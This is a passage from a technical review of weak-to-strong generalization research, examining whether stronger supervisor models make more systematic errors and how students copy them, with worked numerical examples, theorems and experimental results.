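Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They divided 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both test collections, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty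 explains the trend.

These two studies overlap because both used the HuggingFace leaderboard. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of every 100 questions, and models give the true answer to those 3. These questions would make up 3 of the 50 apparent errors of a model that scores 50 percent, but 3 of the 10 apparent errors of a model that scores 90 percent. Stronger models would then seem to share more mistakes partly because the key marked the same correct answers wrong.

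### Asking one model many times

Stronger models may also repeat their own mistakes more consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model makes every time it answers a question from errors that change between attempts. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On the SciQ science questions, inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total.

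Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that how the mix of errors changes as models get stronger depends on the difficulty of the question. They split each model's error into bias, its tendency to favour a particular wrong answer, and variance, its tendency to switch between answers. They mainly tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The researchers used the length of the largest model's reasoning to group questions by difficulty, since accuracy was lower on questions that needed longer reasoning.

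As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions its share tended to rise, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and in the Gemma 3 family. The exception was Llama 3, whose variance share on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with size.

The share of error from variance rose on hard questions because larger models reduced bias faster than variance. Suppose a small model has a bias term of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a bias term of 2 and a variance of 3. Total error falls from 10 to 5, but the share from variance rises from 40 to 60 percent.

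The results on SciQ and on the hardest MMLU questions show opposite trends. They would be compatible if SciQ is easy for most of these models, because Hägele and colleagues also found more consistent errors on easy questions. But the two studies count consistent errors differently, and neither directly tests this explanation.

The evidence that stronger models share more mistakes is also compatible with larger models answering hard questions less consistently. Suppose two models independently answer a question with four options, and each gives the right answer half the time, the same tempting wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and each of the other two 5 percent of the time. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 66 percent of the time. Yet each model's most common answer is correct, so asking either one repeatedly and taking its most common answer would fix the error. Similar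 mistakes across models therefore don't show that any one model makes its mistakes consistently.

How much this variance matters to a student depends on how the supervisor labels the data. If the supervisor samples one answer per example, the student can't predict the random part of that choice. Averaging several answers removes much of the randomness from the label. Hägele and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would remove about 97 percent of the variance. This makes the supervisor stronger and its remaining errors more systematic, as claimed, but only because averaging reduces variance without reducing bias.

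### Retraining models of different sizes

In an older study, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used the more direct method of retraining. For each of five sizes of BERT, an early family of language models, they pretrained 10 models from different seeds and finetuned each one five times, giving 50 versions per task. For the smallest and largest models, the table shows how often two versions of the same size disagreed on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

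| Model | Same pretraining, new finetuning seed | New pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| BERT-Large | 8.6% | 10.1% |

BERT-Large was about 10 points more accurate than BERT-Mini, but its versions disagreed with each other about as often, so disagreement must have been larger relative to its error rate. For example, if the error rate was 25 percent for BERT-Mini and 15 percent for BERT-Large, disagreement between finetuning runs would have been 29 percent of the error rate for BERT-Mini and 57 percent for BERT-Large. By this measure, the weaker model's errors were more repeatable, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

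These models are small and old, and even BERT-Mini was well above chance. But this is one of the few experiments to retrain every model size enough times to separate a model's usual errors from errors specific to one run.

### Chess players below a rating limit

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of human supervisors in chess while holding the student's design fixed. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

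The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the best player each had learned from. The third did not surpass its limit of 1500, so it gained nothing over its best supervisor.

The first two succeeded only when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always plays their most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest are evenly split between four blunders. A perfect imitator finds the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near zero. But if 45 percent of players choose the same blunder, the low-temperature model plays that blunder every time.

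For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in relatively few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make less varied choices. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 with added noise, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. As evidence, they show that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose.

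This fits the claim that stronger supervisors make more systematic errors, but other explanations are possible. Stronger players may choose similar moves because they agree on the good ones, so less variety in moves doesn't prove less variety in mistakes. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models had the same design, so a rating of about 1500 may be near the limit of what a model of that size can learn from such games. Training the same model on games by much stronger players would help distinguish between these explanations.

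The experiment also pooled games from very many supervisors. If one player always brings the queen out too early, the other players' moves can outweigh that habit. A student trained on that player alone would see the habit in every game and could easily copy it. The result is therefore better evidence about many weak supervisors together than about a single one.

### Errors that retreat to hard examples

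As a supervisor improves, it can also make its errors on different examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides the patterns that indicate the right answer into easy ones, which both the supervisor and the student can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. The supervisor is reliable when it labels examples that contain an easy pattern, with or without a hard one, and unreliable when it labels examples that contain only a hard pattern. As in Oh and colleagues' model of easy and hard signals, the student learns the hard patterns from the examples that contain both.

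If this account is right, a larger share of a supervisor's errors might fall on hard examples as it gets stronger. Suppose 600 of 1,000 examples contain an easy pattern and 400 contain only a hard one. The supervisor gradually learns the easy patterns but keeps guessing on the other 400.

| Error rate where there is an easy pattern | Overall accuracy | Errors with an easy pattern | Errors with only a hard pattern |
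|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 240 | 200 |
| 10% | 74% | 60 | 200 |
| 1% | 79.4% | 6 | 200 |

As supervisors get stronger, the share of errors that fall on examples with only a hard pattern rises from 45 to 97 percent. A probe that recognised these examples could locate likely errors much better with the strongest supervisor than with the weakest.

But the student wouldn't necessarily copy these errors just because they are concentrated on hard examples. Here the supervisor is still guessing on those examples, so its labels favour neither answer. In Shin and colleagues' simplified model, it also assigns them a probability of 0.5, so soft labels would show the student that these are guesses. The student is more likely to copy errors if an easy cue points to the wrong answer. A supervisor that follows such a cue and gets 70 percent of the hard examples wrong gives the student a consistent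 error to learn.

Shin and colleagues tested their account with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, training only a simple classifier on the student's internal representation. To estimate which examples contained both patterns, they first set aside those on which the supervisor was least confident, treating them as having only a hard pattern. They then looked among the rest for examples whose representations resembled those of the hard ones. They varied the share of examples with both patterns in the training set from 0 to 100 percent.

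The student generally improved as the share of examples with both patterns rose, but on some of the 19 datasets it did worse than its supervisor, on others it was about equal or slightly better, and on others it approached its ceiling. Where few examples had both patterns, a training set with a high share of them was also small, which may have hurt the student. The sorting was also noisy, and it relies on the supervisor being unsure when it lacks the relevant knowledge, which isn't the case when the supervisor is confidently wrong on a hard example.

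In a simulation where the researchers knew which patterns each example contained, most of the student's gain came from examples with only a hard pattern. They note that real tasks probably have more than two levels of difficulty. A real supervisor that keeps improving would eventually learn some of the hard patterns too, so it would make mistakes on fewer, harder examples.

A stronger model can also get examples wrong that a weaker model gets right. Zhong and colleagues estimated that BERT-Large was more reliable than BERT-Mini on at least 21 percent of the MNLI examples but less reliable on at least 4 percent. On about 0.9 percent of the examples, nearly every BERT-Mini model was right and nearly every BERT-Large model was wrong. Some of these examples had wrong or debatable labels, but others had clearly correct ones. Improving a supervisor can therefore add a few systematic errors while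 removing many others.

### How general the shift is

Whether a supervisor's errors become more systematic as it gets stronger depends on what limited its accuracy. Suppose a supervisor's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1,600 divided by the number of training examples. With 100 examples, the variance is 16, or 80 percent of the total error. With 1,600 examples, the variance is 1, or 20 percent. The additional data makes this supervisor stronger and its errors more systematic, because it reduces the variance but not the bias.

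Now suppose the supervisor was weak because it was too small. Enlarging it reduces its squared bias from 16 to 1 and leaves its variance at 4. This supervisor also becomes stronger, but the share of its error that comes from variance, and so depends on the particular training run, rises from 20 to 80 percent.

Measurements on neural networks don't show a consistent shift toward more or less systematic errors as models get larger. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that bias and variance can both fall as a network gets wider, so the mix depends on which falls faster. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that bias falls steadily with width, while variance first rises and then falls. Errors therefore become less systematic at first, but the mix can shift either way once variance starts to fall.

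The evidence that the mix of errors shifts is strongest in comparisons between general-purpose language models, where more accurate models tend to share more mistakes. It is much weaker for a single supervisor that improves, because the result depends on how hard the questions are and whether researchers retrain the model or only resample its answers. The idea that near-chance supervisors err mostly at random has the least support, since the less accurate models in the comparisons between language models already shared many mistakes.

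Experimenters can't infer from a supervisor's accuracy or size what kind of errors it makes. They could test this directly by retraining supervisors at several levels of accuracy and measuring how well one fixed student can predict each supervisor's wrong labels on new examples.

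## Supervisors nearly as good as the student

When a supervisor is nearly as good as its student, the student has little room to improve on it, so the gain is small even if the labels are excellent. We therefore can't judge the quality of the supervision from the gain alone.

The mathematics experiments in *Trust Functions* illustrate this with a fixed student. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on answers from three supervisors, then tested it on AIME competition problems. For comparison, they also trained it on the same number of correct answers.

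| Supervisor's score | Student's score | Gain in points | Score after training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 26.0% | 21.7 | 27.4% |
| 10.9% | 27.2% | 16.3 | 28.7% |
| 18.9% | 26.8% | 7.9 | 28.4% |

The gain fell by almost two thirds as the supervisor improved, but the student's final score changed by little more than a point. The third supervisor was the untrained student itself. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the answers, since Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

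### Little room to improve, or shared errors

A small gain over the supervisor can mean that the supervisor left little to correct, or that the student shares the supervisor's remaining errors. The strong ceiling, which is the score the student model reaches when trained on correct labels, helps separate these explanations. If the supervisor scores 88 percent, the student 89 and the ceiling is 90, the student has made half of the available improvement. If the ceiling is 97, the student could have fixed many more errors with correct labels than it did with weak ones.

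In the second case, it also helps to check how the student, before training on the weak labels, answered the questions that the supervisor got wrong. If it gave the same wrong answers, the weak labels reinforced errors it already had from pretraining. If it answered correctly, it learned the errors from the supervisor.

A supervisor nearly as good as its student is likely to share the student's errors, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisor more when the two were closer in size. With the same supervisor, larger students copied fewer of its errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

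Copying the supervisor does a student less damage when the supervisor is good. In reward modeling, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. When the supervisor was nearly as good as the student, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor after training. Write $d(f,g)$ for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, $f^*$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $f_s$ for the trained student. They prove that

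$$
d(f_s,f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w,f^*) - d(f_s,f_w).
$$

The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining error on the weak labels. The student's true error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to unlimited weak labels. The set of functions the student can learn must contain the true function and be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Training only a linear layer on top of a frozen model satisfies convexity. The theorem places no restrictions on the supervisor's predictions.

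The proof is geometric. The trained student is the point in its set that lies closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, a small step from there towards the truth stays inside the set, so it can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The directions from the student to the truth and to the supervisor therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

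Suppose two inputs, A and B, are equally common, and the student always gives the same prediction for both. The correct value is 10 for each, but the supervisor predicts 11 for A and 15 for B, so its mean squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The student fits these labels best by predicting 13 for both inputs, which gives it an error of 9 and a misfit of (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The gain is 13 − 9 = 4, which equals the misfit.

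The gain can also be larger than the misfit. If the student can't predict anything above 12, it predicts 12 for both inputs. Its error falls to 4 and the misfit rises to 5, so the gain is 9.

A larger misfit doesn't necessarily mean a better student. Random noise in the weak labels increases the misfit and the measured gain, but with unlimited labels a linear student learns the same function as it would without the noise.

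### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee can fail badly if the student can't represent the truth. If the correct values in the first example were 10 for A and 14 for B, the supervisor's error would be only 1, but the student would still predict 13 for both and have an error of 5. The misfit would still be 4, so the formula would put the student's error at or below −3, which is impossible.

Charikar and colleagues prove a second version that allows for a small error $\varepsilon$ in the student's best possible predictions and for a limited number of labels. The correction terms it adds can easily exceed the gain available from a supervisor nearly as good as the student. Even with unlimited labels, the proof adds at least $2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\, d(f_w,f^*)}$ to the upper bound on the student's error. If the best possible error is 0.0100 and the supervisor's error is 0.0121,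 this comes to 0.042. The bound would then guarantee an improvement only if the misfit were more than three times the supervisor's error. The correction for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

The relationship held more closely in experiments than these corrections suggest. On artificial regression tasks, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, even when the researchers added a nonlinear function that made the student's set non-convex. They found a similar pattern when predicting the properties of molecules, scoring essays and rating French reviews.

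The molecule experiments used one student, a pretrained model called MolBERT with a new linear layer, and eight much smaller supervisors. The theorem's basic formula subtracts the misfit from the supervisor's error to estimate the student's error. On ESOL, a solubility dataset, it gave −0.89 for the student trained by the best supervisor. That student's actual error was 1.39, so the formula considerably overstated the improvement.

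The same difference was still useful for ranking supervisors. On two of the three molecule datasets, the supervisor with the lowest difference produced the best student. On the third, its student had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. This method requires some correct labels to estimate each supervisor's error.

When the supervisor is better than the student, the disagreement between them (the misfit) measures a loss instead of a gain. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their artificial tasks, and the misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost relative to its supervisor. The same happened with the original models when they had little pretraining data, because the larger network had learned a worse representation than the smaller one. When the two models are about equally good, it may be unclear which is better, so the amount of disagreement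 doesn't show whether the student gained or lost.

### Later versions of the theorem

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xu and colleagues point out that this version still needs a convex set, which classifiers that turn scores into probabilities usually don't have. The extended result also has a correction term with no explicit formula. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for regression with a loss that compares probability distributions.

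Xu and colleagues drop both the convexity condition and the requirement that the student can represent the truth. Their inequality holds on average over training runs. For squared error, the correction is

$$
2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f_s-f^*)^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f_s-\bar f_w)^2},
$$

where $\bar f_w$ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. The correction vanishes if the student predicts this average instead of copying its own supervisor.

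They give an example in which this happens. The student is a very large ridge regression with random features, and it has $n$ weak labels for inputs with $d$ dimensions, where $n$ is smaller than $d$. As all these numbers grow, the misfit approaches

$$
B\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right),
$$

where $B$ is the variance of the supervisor's predictions between training runs. If $B$ is 0.04 and there are half as many labels as dimensions, the gain is about 0.02. A supervisor that varies less between runs, with a $B$ of 0.004, allows a gain of only 0.002. The gain also disappears as $n$ approaches $d$, because the student then copies its supervisor.

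### When the two models hardly disagree

A low level of disagreement limits the gain in classification too, although Charikar and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it. On a two-class task, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so

$$
\text{gain} = (\text{share where only the student is right}) - (\text{share where only the supervisor is right}).
$$

If the student and supervisor disagree on 3 percent of examples and the student is right on two thirds of those, the student gains 2 − 1 = 1 point over the supervisor. If it were right on all of them, it would gain 3 points at most. A supervisor with 88 percent accuracy makes 120 errors per 1,000 examples, and the student repeats at least 90 of them because the two disagree on only 30 examples.

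Low disagreement between the student and the supervisor can be harmless when the supervisor is accurate. If the supervisor is 99 percent accurate, even a perfect student would disagree with it on only 1 percent of examples. If the supervisor is 70 percent accurate, a student that disagrees with it that rarely has copied nearly all of its errors. These cases can look identical without correct labels.

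Researchers also need a large enough test set to measure how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. If the two disagree on 3 percent of 1,000 examples, the measurement rests on only 30 examples.

### A supervisor equal to the student

In self-distillation, the supervisor and the student have the same architecture. In self-training, a closely related method, a model learns from labels that it or an earlier copy produced. Since the student can represent all of its supervisor's predictions, it can improve on the supervisor only if training filters out some of the supervisor's errors.

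*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) shows how this can happen in ridge regression. The supervisor learns from labels with random noise, and the student then trains on the supervisor's predictions for the same inputs, with the same penalty on large weights. The second round of training shrinks the weights again, which reduces the variance caused by noise but increases bias.

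If a model has a single weight whose true value is 1, and a penalty halves the weight in each round, then without noise the supervisor learns 0.5 and the student learns 0.25. The student's penalty also halves any noise in the supervisor's weight, so the variance of that noise falls to a quarter.

| Variance of the supervisor's weight | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
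| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

The student does better only when the variance exceeds about 0.42. In this simple case, a larger penalty on the supervisor would work just as well. Das and Sanghavi prove that self-distillation can beat even the best choice of penalty if the student trains on the right mixture of the supervisor's predictions and the original labels. This can happen, for example, when the labels are very noisy and the true pattern lies mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In other cases, self-distillation gives no improvement.

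They also prove a result for two-class tasks with cross-entropy loss. If a fraction $p$ of the supervisor's training labels are wrong at random, there are three possible outcomes:

- With few wrong labels, both models are perfect.
- Within an intermediate range, the supervisor's accuracy is $1-p$ and the student's is 100 percent.
- With more wrong labels, both models have an accuracy of $1-p$.

For one choice of penalty, the proof guarantees the intermediate outcome when $p$ is between 0.378 and 0.444. A supervisor with 60 percent accuracy can therefore produce a perfect student with the same architecture.

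This works because the supervisor is less confident about the mislabelled examples. The student combines the supervisor's soft labels across similar examples, which can move its predictions for the mislabelled ones back to the correct side of 0.5. Hard labels would remove this benefit because, within this range, the supervisor's most likely class for each training example is the noisy label it was trained on. A student trained on hard labels would repeat the supervisor's training and end up with the same model. The proof also assumes unusually tidy data, in which all examples of a class are equally similar to each other and examples of different classes have no similarity.

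Das and Sanghavi's experiments with image classifiers support the link with label noise. Self-distillation produced no gain when the original labels were correct, and it helped more as the share of corrupted labels grew.

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) shows that self-distillation effectively averages labels among examples with similar features. This helps at first, but performance falls with further rounds. The paper also identifies a limit on label corruption and a minimum number of rounds for perfect accuracy. When label noise is high, one round with refined labels works better than several rounds with the supervisor's direct output.

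In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learns from correct labels, so a second copy of the model has less random noise to remove. If the supervisor hasn't been trained on the task, it can equal the student and still be well below what the student could reach, so there may be room to improve. In *Trust Functions*, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 52.6 percent on five sets of general-knowledge questions before any training on the task. Training it on its own answers raised the average to 59.2 percent, and training it on correct answers raised it to 61.9 percent.

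### Relabelling by the student

EleutherAI tested a form of self-training that begins with a weaker supervisor. Qwen1.5 0.5B first supervised Llama 3 8B in the usual way. The trained student then relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B learned from the new labels. The researchers did two rounds of this relabelling and retraining.

After two rounds, performance did not consistently improve on that of the original student, although they had good reason to expect it would. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training examples, its labels are better than the original ones. A second student that copied those labels perfectly would be as good as the first, and one that filtered out some of the errors would be better.

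EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. Alternatively, the first student's remaining errors may have been easy for a fresh copy to learn. The two models had the same architecture and pretraining, so the second could represent everything the first had learned. The misfit theorem also predicts no further gain in an idealised version of this experiment, because a student that can fit its labels exactly has a misfit of zero.

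The first student had probably also gained some of the benefit already, because EleutherAI's default confidence loss mixes the student's own predictions into its training labels. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and EleutherAI notes that its negative results may not apply to larger models. It also warns that many more rounds might lead the student to whichever pattern is most prominent in the model, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

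### Training through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step in model size with several small ones. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, for three rounds of training in all.

On chess, bootstrapping improved PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it flattened with direct training. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

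Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR varied with the size gap between supervisor and student. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps could recover more than one large step. On the language tasks and in reward modeling, PGR was about the same or higher when the gap was large, so small steps had no such advantage.

In an invented example, the first supervisor has 60 percent accuracy, and the three larger models have ceilings of 70, 80 and 90 percent.

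| Pattern | PGR for each small step | PGR for one large step | Final accuracy with three steps | Final accuracy with one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR falls with the gap, as on chess | 40% | 5% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| PGR rises with the gap, as on language tasks | 30% | 50% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| PGR stays constant, as in reward modeling | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 63.0% |

Even if PGR stays constant, bootstrapping should do slightly better, because the last student has a better supervisor. Burns and colleagues found no such improvement in reward modeling. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the last student may have recovered less of the gap because its supervisor had learned from weak labels.

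The second explanation would also help reconcile the language results with those for a fixed student. A larger supervisor normally raised both PGR and student accuracy on these tasks, which suggests that intermediate models should help. But those supervisors had learned from correct labels, whereas an intermediate model in a chain has already learned some of the first supervisor's mistakes.

### Whether errors accumulate along a chain

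*Trust Functions* more recently tested a chain of models on chess puzzles, starting with Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 6.9 percent of them, and ending with Qwen3-14B. The researchers ran the chain with and without the paper's learned filter for weak labels. All figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from 0.6B, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
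| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from 0.6B, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The unfiltered chain ended only 1 point better than a single step, so errors didn't accumulate enough to make it worse. This fits Burns and colleagues' explanation. One step from the smallest model already gave the 14B student a PGR of about 94 percent, which left little for intermediate models to add. The chain helped the 4B student most, which had the lowest PGR with one step, about 68 percent.

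With filtering, the chain's advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 4.1 for the 14B one. The final student also scored 2.1 points higher than one trained in a single filtered step from an 8B supervisor. Removing likely errors from the labels before passing them on therefore seems to matter more than adding intermediate models.

However, the filter had learned from puzzles with correct solutions, so this chain had reliable information that a weak supervisor alone couldn't provide. The filtered students also outperformed those trained on correct solutions mainly because of which puzzles they trained on. In the single-step experiment, replacing the remaining wrong labels with the official solutions lowered the 14B student's score only from 44.1 to 43.6 percent.

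A chain of models could improve at every step by correcting many of the first supervisor's random errors while still repeating its systematic ones. Final accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would need to track which of the first supervisor's mistakes each later model repeats and which new ones it adds.

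## Whether mid-strength supervisors make the errors hardest to correct

Mid-strength supervisors arguably do the most harm because they make many errors and most of these are systematic. Students copy systematic errors, whereas random ones average out over enough labels. Near-chance supervisors also make many errors, but mostly random ones. Near-peer supervisors make few errors, though these are systematic. The number of copied errors should therefore peak in the middle of the range.

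The claim that mid-strength supervisors make errors hardest to correct could mean that a student is more likely to copy any given error from them, or that it copies more of their errors in total. Either can be true without the other, because the total also depends on how many errors the supervisor makes.

### A simple model of copied errors

Suppose a supervisor mislabels a share $e$ of examples, a share $r$ of those errors is systematic for the student, and the trained student repeats a share $k$ of the systematic ones. If the random errors average out completely, then

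$$
\text{copied error} = e \times r \times k.
$$

The table uses invented numbers, with a copying rate $k$ of 0.8 throughout. In one version the systematic share rises as the supervisor improves, and in the other it stays at 0.5.

| Supervisor | Error rate | Rising systematic share | Copied error with rising share | Copied error with constant share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-chance | 48% | 0.1 | 3.8 points | 19.2 points |
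| Mid-strength | 30% | 0.6 | 14.4 points | 12.0 points |
| Near-peer | 10% | 0.9 | 7.2 points | 4.0 points |

The student copies the most errors from a mid-strength supervisor only if the systematic share of supervisor errors rises with supervisor strength. Even then, the student copies a smaller proportion of the mid-strength supervisor's errors (48 percent) than of the near-peer supervisor's (72 percent). The mid-strength supervisor passes on more errors only because it makes three times as many.

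Copied errors increase as the supervisor improves only if $r \times k$ grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The error rate shrinks by a factor of 1.6 between the first two supervisors, so if the mid-strength share is 0.6, copied errors peak there only if the near-chance share is below 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Copied errors must fall after the mid-strength supervisor in this example, because $r \times k$ would have to triple from 0.48 to offset the lower error rate, and it can't exceed 1. The argument therefore depends mainly on how random the near-chance errors are.

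The same condition appears if the systematic share rises in a straight line, from $r_0$ at chance to 1 for a perfect supervisor. Copied errors are then proportional to $e - 2(1-r_0)e^2$, which is largest when

$$
e = \frac{1}{4(1-r_0)}.
$$

If a near-chance supervisor's errors are entirely random, the number of copied errors peaks at a supervisor error rate of 25 percent. If 30 percent of those near-chance errors are systematic, the peak moves to an error rate of about 36 percent. If at least half are systematic, the number of copied errors is highest when the supervisor is at chance, and every improvement in the supervisor reduces it.

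If the ceiling is 100 percent and the student makes only copied errors, the rising share in this model gives student accuracies of about 96, 86 and 93 percent, so the near-chance supervisor surprisingly produces the best student. PGR equals $1 - r \times k$ in this model, so it falls from 0.92 to 0.52 to 0.28 as the supervisor improves.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported that performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with supervisor size, with no dip for mid-sized supervisors. This counts against the idea that a mid-strength supervisor is the worst choice in practice. It is weaker evidence about whether students copy their supervisors' errors, because random errors average out only with enough labels, and a student with too few may do badly without copying anything. A median over 22 datasets could also hide dips at different supervisor sizes on different datasets.

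### How random near-chance errors are

Wu and Sahai give the best theoretical support for the first premise, but their model is idealised. Evidence from real language models is less favourable, because even the less accurate models on public leaderboards shared many of their wrong answers. Nobody has measured what share of errors is systematic in finetuned supervisors close to chance, so we don't know whether it is low enough for a peak.

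### Distractors that catch mid-sized models

The best evidence for the mid-strength hypothesis comes from tasks on which medium-sized models do worse than both smaller and larger ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. People agreed with the intended answers on these tasks at least 98 percent of the time, so the tasks were not hard or ambiguous for them.

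Some of the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with the word "not" inserted. A model that can answer the original question but ignores the "not" will choose the wrong answer. In another task, the model must round a number to a given number of significant figures, and the wrong option is the same number rounded to decimal places instead.

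Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, so they score below chance, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. This explanation closely matches the mid-strength argument, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and didn't test it. On several of the six tasks, the largest model scored close to or below the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model was near chance.

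The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on two of the prize tasks falls below chance at around $10^{22}$ training operations. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge from a bet's odds whether it was worth taking. The outcome matches the odds in every example in the prompt but not in the final question, so a model that judges by outcomes gets it wrong. In Repetitive Algebra, most of the worked examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different one. The largest PaLM model, trained with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, had recovered on Hindsight Neglect. On Repetitive Algebra, PaLM had improved with size throughout.

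Ordinary tests can contain distractors too. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same fall and recovery on hard MMLU questions. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models were confident in the answer that would be right without "doesn't" and gave the correct answer the lowest probability. Fairly weak models can therefore make highly systematic errors, which counts against the premise that weak models mostly guess.

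A few questions with distractors could be enough to produce a peak. In an invented example, a dataset has 800 ordinary questions and 200 with a distractor, each with two possible answers. The student can recognise the questions with a distractor, has plenty of labels, and learns whether the supervisor usually follows the distractor.

| Supervisor | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy with a distractor | Overall accuracy | Supervisor's errors | Student's errors |
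|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52% | 52% | 52% | 480 | 0 |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 68% | 320 | 200 |
| Large | 95% | 80% | 92% | 80 | 0 |

The student copies the medium supervisor's 160 errors on the distractor questions and makes 40 new ones, because it chooses the distractor even where the supervisor didn't. It corrects all of the other two supervisors' errors. If the medium supervisor were right on 55 percent of the distractor questions, the student would correct all of that supervisor's errors too, and the peak would disappear.

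However, the contest gave models only a prompt, while weak supervisors usually train on thousands of correct labels, which would penalise them for following the distractor. Even one worked example in the prompt helped the largest PaLM model on all four tasks where performance had kept falling with size, and none of the four still showed a steady fall. But training on correct labels may not always be enough, since Burns and colleagues mention language datasets on which larger models did worse even with correct labels.

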